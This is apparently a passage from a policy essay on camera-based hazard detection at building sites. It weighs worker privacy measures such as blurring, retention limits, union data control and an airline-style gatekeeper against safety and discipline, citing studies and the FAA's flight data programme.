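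If the system monitors people, it should warn the worker before it reports to a manager. EU-OSHA's *Towards transparency* describes a British wearable for posture risks that beeps or buzzes and shows wearers their own results, while safety staff see only anonymous group figures. This works for posture because wearers can correct it themselves. A labourer cannot always refit a missing guardrail, so the supervisor needs to know its location as soon as the labourer is warned, but does not need the labourer's name.

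The same guide describes insoles from a French developer that turn on location tracking only in an emergency. This prevents the firm from mapping everyone's breaks. But if the alarm fails, rescuers have no location for the worker, and planners cannot use the data to see where people on foot and loaders cross paths.

### What blurring does to detection

Firms can hide workers' appearance before or after the software checks for hazards. *AR-Facilitated Safety Inspection and Fall Hazard Detection on Construction Sites* (2024) mentions a system that blurs faces when it saves video frames. If the detector has already analysed the unblurred image in memory, blurring the saved copy does not reduce its accuracy, but it makes the clip less useful to a person who later has to decide whether the alert was right.

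Blurring images before analysis protects workers' privacy better, because the clear image need not reach the vendor's servers, but it can make the software miss people. Singh and Seif (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection*, measured this at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They generated 55 short artificial videos of construction sites, 27 of which showed a worker under a suspended load. They disguised the workers' whole bodies in four ways and ran the same hazard detector on every version. The hazard score below combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall, and a perfect score is 1.

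| Workers' bodies | Worker detections kept | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% (baseline) | 0.757 |
| Cartoon version | 88.9% | 0.767 |
| Outlines only | 80.2% | 0.742 |
| Pixelated | 63.1% | 0.762 |
| Blurred | 41.4% | 0.671 |

Blurring, the most familiar method, performed worst. The detector lost nearly six in ten of the workers it had found in the clear video. The hazard score fell less, because the system could still recognise a dangerous lift from the frames in which it found the worker. The other three methods scored about the same as clear video, and 55 clips are too few to read much into the small differences between them. Disguising the workers also made the detector lose 13 to 23% of the loads, although the loads were unaltered. Singh and Seif suggest that the detector uses nearby people as context.

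The test has limits. The videos were artificial, and the people who labelled them often disagreed about which ones were dangerous, so a third person had to decide. The researchers did not measure whether a colleague could still recognise the disguised workers. They also did not test PPE, and a cartoon version that preserves a worker's shape could easily erase his harness strap.

Results from other industries suggest that disguising images would reduce accuracy most for small objects. De Coninck, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry*, trained software to distort the whole image while keeping the information needed for a particular task. They trained it against a second model that reconstructed the original image, so that the distortion would be hard to reverse. In a woodworking shop, accuracy for large planks fell by 2%, from 0.744 to 0.729, but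 accuracy for small ones fell by 43%, from 0.399 to 0.227. On that evidence, a contractor could probably disguise images used to detect people near excavators, but should test harness detection separately before relying on it.

When the camera is far away, hiding only faces reduces accuracy much less than blurring whole bodies. *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?* (2023) found no significant loss from training on images with hidden faces where the faces were small. With whole bodies blurred, one accuracy score fell from 55.7 to 17.8, and realistic artificial bodies raised it only to 24.0. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews other tests with a similar pattern. But De Coninck and colleagues report that people who know a worker may still recognise him by his walk or posture, especially in a small team. If only four men are working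 on the fifth floor, their foreman can probably tell who is who without seeing their faces. Blurring therefore protects workers better against a vendor or an insurer than against the people who decide whether to keep them on.

Processing video on the site also keeps it from outsiders. But the site then usually cannot use the larger cloud model, and a fire or theft could destroy the only copy of the evidence.

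### How long to keep footage, and who may open it

If the system overwrites its continuous recording after 72 hours, a manager cannot review a month of a worker's footage, but an injured worker may lose evidence. A firm can reduce that risk by saving the relevant footage whenever someone is hurt or reports a near miss, and by letting workers as well as managers request that footage be saved. Someone outside the contractor's management should confirm that it was saved.

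Reporting alerts by group prevents managers from ranking individual workers, but it gives little privacy to people in very small groups, such as a crew of two. A firm could refuse to report on groups smaller than ten, but many subcontractors' crews would then never appear in the reports. Sorting alerts by location is usually better, and it needs no minimum crew size if enough people pass through each location. But then nobody sees when one worker needs help, for instance because his harness doesn't fit.

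Anonymous devices have a similar weakness. Hess and colleagues describe armbands that a firm assigns to workers at random each day, so that the dashboard shows a device rather than a person. The firm could still work out who wore which armband, and did so during the pandemic to trace contacts of infected workers. That was a reasonable use, but it showed that the workers' anonymity depended on the firm choosing not to identify them.

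Giving workers a share of control over access is a stronger protection. At a Swedish mining company, an agreement with workers' representatives puts all the data from a monitoring system on a hard drive that the union owns. According to EU-OSHA, only the union has access, except that rescue teams get location data in an emergency. The agreement goes much further than the Ontario factory agreement described earlier, in which the firm kept the recordings. The mine's managers cannot quietly break their promise, because they don't have the data.

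Exclusive union control could keep a safety engineer from studying data needed to redesign a haul road. On a building site, it might work better to require both the safety manager and a workers' representative to approve opening a stored clip. They could override this rule for a rescue, and the system would log the override automatically. Live alarms would not need approval.

### Keeping alerts out of disciplinary files

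In the earlier 20-camera example, 36 of the 98 alerts that passed review each day were false. A rule against discipline based on automated alerts keeps such errors off workers' files and removes one reason for workers to hide near misses. Its main drawback is that it weakens whatever deterrent the cameras provide.

A right to contest an alert is a weaker safeguard. If workers challenged one in four of those 36 false alerts and won every time, 27 would remain at the end of the day. Workers who don't speak the site's main language or who expect to leave that week are the least likely to complain. Workers still need the right for the few records that affect their jobs. A decision within two working days would reach most agency workers before they left, and the interpreter should be someone other than the manager who sent the alert. One drawback is that the firm has to keep the disputed clip,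 including its images of everyone else, until the case ends.

### Publishing errors and setting an end date

Workers can judge a system better if they know how often it is wrong. A contractor could stage 138 hazards in ordinary working conditions and publish how many the system detected. If the true recall is about 90%, that number of tests measures it to within roughly five percentage points:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

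The contractor should also publish the number of false alarms per camera per day. Someone other than the vendor should choose the tests, because a vendor has an incentive to stage them in good light. De Coninck and colleagues' industrial partners suggested outside validators, including universities and unions. To avoid publicizing the cameras' blind spots, the contractor could publish only the overall rate and tell the safety committee where the blind spots are. The committee would then have to get them fixed.

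An end date makes the firm justify continuing a trial, which otherwise tends to become permanent because nobody has to decide anything. But a single site is far too small to show a drop in injuries, so requiring one would shut down good systems along with useless ones. It would be fairer to judge a system after six months by how quickly staff repaired the hazards in the alerts, whether inspectors still found planted test hazards, and what the contractor had changed in how it planned the work. An independent evaluator could then pool injury counts across many sites over several years. The end date should apply to recording, because an excavator alarm that stores nothing does too little harm to justify switching it off while people debate the evidence.

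### How airlines monitor pilots

Airlines have used a similar arrangement for decades. Many US airlines take part in a voluntary programme that analyses data from ordinary flights to find dangers before they cause a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), explains how the programme works.

A recorder on the aircraft stores measurements such as speed and descent rate. Software on the ground flags events that exceed a limit, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute on approach. Early in the process, the software hides anything that could identify the crew. A team of pilots and airline staff then checks whether each event was real, because an aircraft that switches to a parallel runway, for instance, can look as if it has drifted off course.

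The team mostly looks for patterns. If many crews descend too fast at one airport, the approach procedure may be at fault, and retraining one pilot would not fix it. The FAA considers combined data more useful than records of single flights for finding root causes. The equivalent on a building site would be noticing that workers from five subcontractors had all gone to the same unguarded edge.

Sometimes the team needs to ask a pilot what happened. Only a *gatekeeper*, typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link an event to a name, and only for a limited period. Nobody may contact the pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and normally the gatekeeper is the one who contacts the pilot.

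FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal regulation, bars the agency from using data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would not continue to take part without such a rule. The agency first proposed to ban only punitive uses and keep the right to take "remedial" action, but dropped that distinction after most commenters objected.

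The regulation does not bind the airline as an employer, so the airline and its pilots have to fill that gap with an agreement. IFALPA's *Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)*, a template from the international pilots' federation, requires airlines to keep records of any follow-up in a confidential database and out of the pilot's file.

Airlines also have to act on what they find. If an airline fails to correct a danger that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw approval, and with it the protection for later data. The protection covers only the data, so the FAA can still punish the same violation if an inspector sees it in person. The agency also uses the combined data to decide where to send inspectors.

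Twelve American operators had such programmes in 2001. PolicyRisk's *FAA Seeks Renewal for Flight Safety Data Sharing Program* (2026) counts 57, with 12 more on the way. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union of more than 80,000 pilots, has supported the FAA's continued collection of information about them. This is good evidence that employers and a strong union can both accept detailed monitoring, but weaker evidence that the monitoring prevents accidents. The FAA relied on a demonstration study that concluded the information was valuable for safety, not on a comparison of crashes with and without a programme.

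### What a building site lacks

An airline pilot usually has one employer, a union and a job that lasts for years. The man on the fifth floor may work under an agency, a subcontractor and a main contractor, and may leave the site in two weeks. If his subcontractor signs an agreement like the pilots', it does not bind the main contractor, which owns the camera. An agreement between the main contractor and its own staff does not cover him either.

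The site's client could close this gap by contractually requiring the main contractor to promise the same protections to everyone with a site pass, and requiring every subcontract to repeat them. The client could also withhold payment if the contractor broke that promise. A public client that already requires the cameras, as Hong Kong's government does on its larger contracts, has the power and a good reason to do this.

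The gatekeeper is harder to replace. Where no union represents the crews, workers could elect someone, but an elected labourer may need the main contractor's goodwill to get work on the next site. A union official or an independent body that covers many sites would be safer. The client should pay for this person, since a gatekeeper paid by the main contractor has a conflict of interest. Small house builders probably cannot afford one, and would do better with alarms that store no data.

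Flight data are also easier to anonymise than video, in which a worker may be recognisable by their walk. And while a pilot's colleagues on the ground did not see the approach, a foreman often saw the worker at the edge and already knows who it was, whatever the rules about data.

### One missing harness under two designs

The table shows how two hypothetical systems handle the alert from the unguarded edge. In both cases, the man has no harness and an earlier crew left the guardrail off.

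| When | Disciplinary log | Protected safety record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The software detects him, matches his badge and sends a clip to a manager's dashboard. | The software detects him and sets off a light and siren at the edge. The supervisor gets the location but no name. |
| 10:15 | He is still working there, because nothing has warned him. | He has stepped back, and the foreman has put up a temporary barrier. |
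| 17:30 | The manager opens the clip and records a violation under his name. | The supervisor has closed the alert with a photograph of the refitted rail. |
| Next day | His pass does not open the gate. | The gatekeeper and the safety manager open the recording together and find the crew removing the rail for a pallet. The gatekeeper talks to both crews. |
| Day 3 | The continuous recording is still there for other searches. | The system overwrites the continuous recording. |
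| Day 30 | The clip and his name stay in the log. | The system deletes the blurred clip and the gatekeeper's link to his name. |
| End of project | The log goes into the contractor's central database. | The contractor keeps only totals by cause, such as "rail removed for delivery". |

The second design protects the man better both at 10:05, when he might fall, and the next morning. It also gives the contractor a reason to fit a loading gate. The first design never would, because the manager stops looking once he has found somebody to blame.

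This design takes more work, though. If the gatekeeper spent half an hour on each of the 98 alerts that pass review each day on the example site, the follow-up would take 49 hours a day. The gatekeeper would have to choose perhaps four serious cases a day and leave the rest to the supervisor. Also, if the man ignores a sound anchor every month, the link to his name disappears before anyone sees the pattern.

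### Four hard cases

If a loader operator repeatedly drives at speed through a crowded walkway, other workers would rightly object to a system that protected him from all consequences, because it would put them at risk. The airline rule suggests an exception for deliberate acts. On a site, the gatekeeper and the safety manager could take him off the machine at once, on full pay, and decide within a day whether he acted deliberately and put others in serious danger. If they agree that he did, he loses the protection for that conduct. They should hear his account first, since he may have been told to hurry. Whatever they decide, a supervisor who sees him do it can use ordinary disciplinary procedures. The contractor may send supervisors to a walkway with many alerts, but not to wait for one particular man, because that would largely defeat the protection.

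A contractor cannot promise to keep footage of a fatal accident private, because courts and safety inspectors can demand it whatever the firm has agreed with its workers. The airline arrangement has had the same problem. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) covers release of the data to the public, but AVweb's *FOQA*, an older article on the programmes, lists use in civil lawsuits among the industry's fears. A contractor should tell workers from the start that the protection does not extend to a death or serious injury. After either, the system should immediately stop deleting footage, and the gatekeeper should hold a second copy. If a worker died in a fall after a guardrail came off, the family could then obtain footage of the hour in which the rail came off as well as the seconds before the fall.

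An insurer may offer a lower premium in return for clips of individual workers. The contractor should refuse a general request, even if it loses the discount, because the insurer could keep the clips for years and use them to dispute a claim. Sharing counts of alerts by place and cause does workers little harm, and the pilots' template similarly allows an airline to pass on data that cannot identify a pilot or a flight. If an injured worker makes a claim, both sides should get the same complete recording. Otherwise the contractor could supply only the ten seconds that show the worker without a harness and let the system overwrite the rest.

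The protected design is weakest when a main contractor tells a subcontractor not to bring a worker back and gives no reason. On paper, nobody has disciplined the worker. A contract could require a written reason for every removal, a statement of whether anyone had opened footage of the worker, and a hearing within two days. The worker should receive his lost wages if the contractor cannot justify the removal.

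The contractor might still invent a reason for removing someone, but the gatekeeper could check whether workers with alerts are removed more often. Suppose 300 people work on a site and 40 of them had an alert last month. If the contractor has since removed eight of those 40 and only five of the other 260, the rates are 20% and about 2%. Some of those eight may have done something dangerous that a supervisor saw, so the gap would not prove that managers were using the alerts, but it would give the client good reason to ask. To make this comparison, the gatekeeper has to keep names for at least a month, which is a real loss of privacy but probably justified.

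### Is punishment what makes the cameras work?

A sceptical site manager could accept all this and still object that it removes the threat of a penalty, which is what makes monitoring work. Drivers near the AI traffic cameras in southern China presumably took more care because they expected a fine, and might have ignored a polite message. If workers learn that there is no penalty for leaving a harness unclipped, some will leave it unclipped.

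This objection is serious, particularly when it concerns people who endanger others. But the edge alarm in Bangkok changed workers' behaviour, at least for a few days, without identifying or punishing anyone. The field experiment on monitoring described earlier gives some support to both sides, because monitoring with harsh incentives improved the quality of people's work but made them less punctual. None of these studies compared coaching with punishment on a building site.

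Punishment also has to prevent more injuries than it causes by discouraging workers from reporting hazards. Suppose that 30 of every 100 injuries begin with a lapse that a camera can detect, and the other 70 begin with something else, such as a loose scaffold board. If the threat of discipline prevents a fifth of the first group, there are six fewer injuries. But if workers also report fewer hazards, and injuries in the second group rise by 9% as a result, there are about six more, which cancels the benefit. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a contractor cannot judge punishment by harness use alone.

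A contractor could test this by randomly assigning some sites to coaching and others to formal warnings. All sites would have the same cameras and alarms. Observers would count harness use, including in places the cameras do not cover, and the contractor would track near-miss reports per 1,000 hours worked. Detecting a difference between 80% and 85% harness use would take about 900 independent observations in each group. The trial would need more observations than that because workers on the same site tend to behave similarly, but a large firm could still manage it.

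Enforcement could also target the people who control the hazard. A client could withhold part of a payment when a contractor leaves an edge unguarded for more than an hour after an alert, much as an airline risks losing its protection if it ignores a danger that appears in its data. The contractor might then make the software less sensitive to reduce the number of alerts. The staged tests would reveal this if someone other than the contractor ran them.
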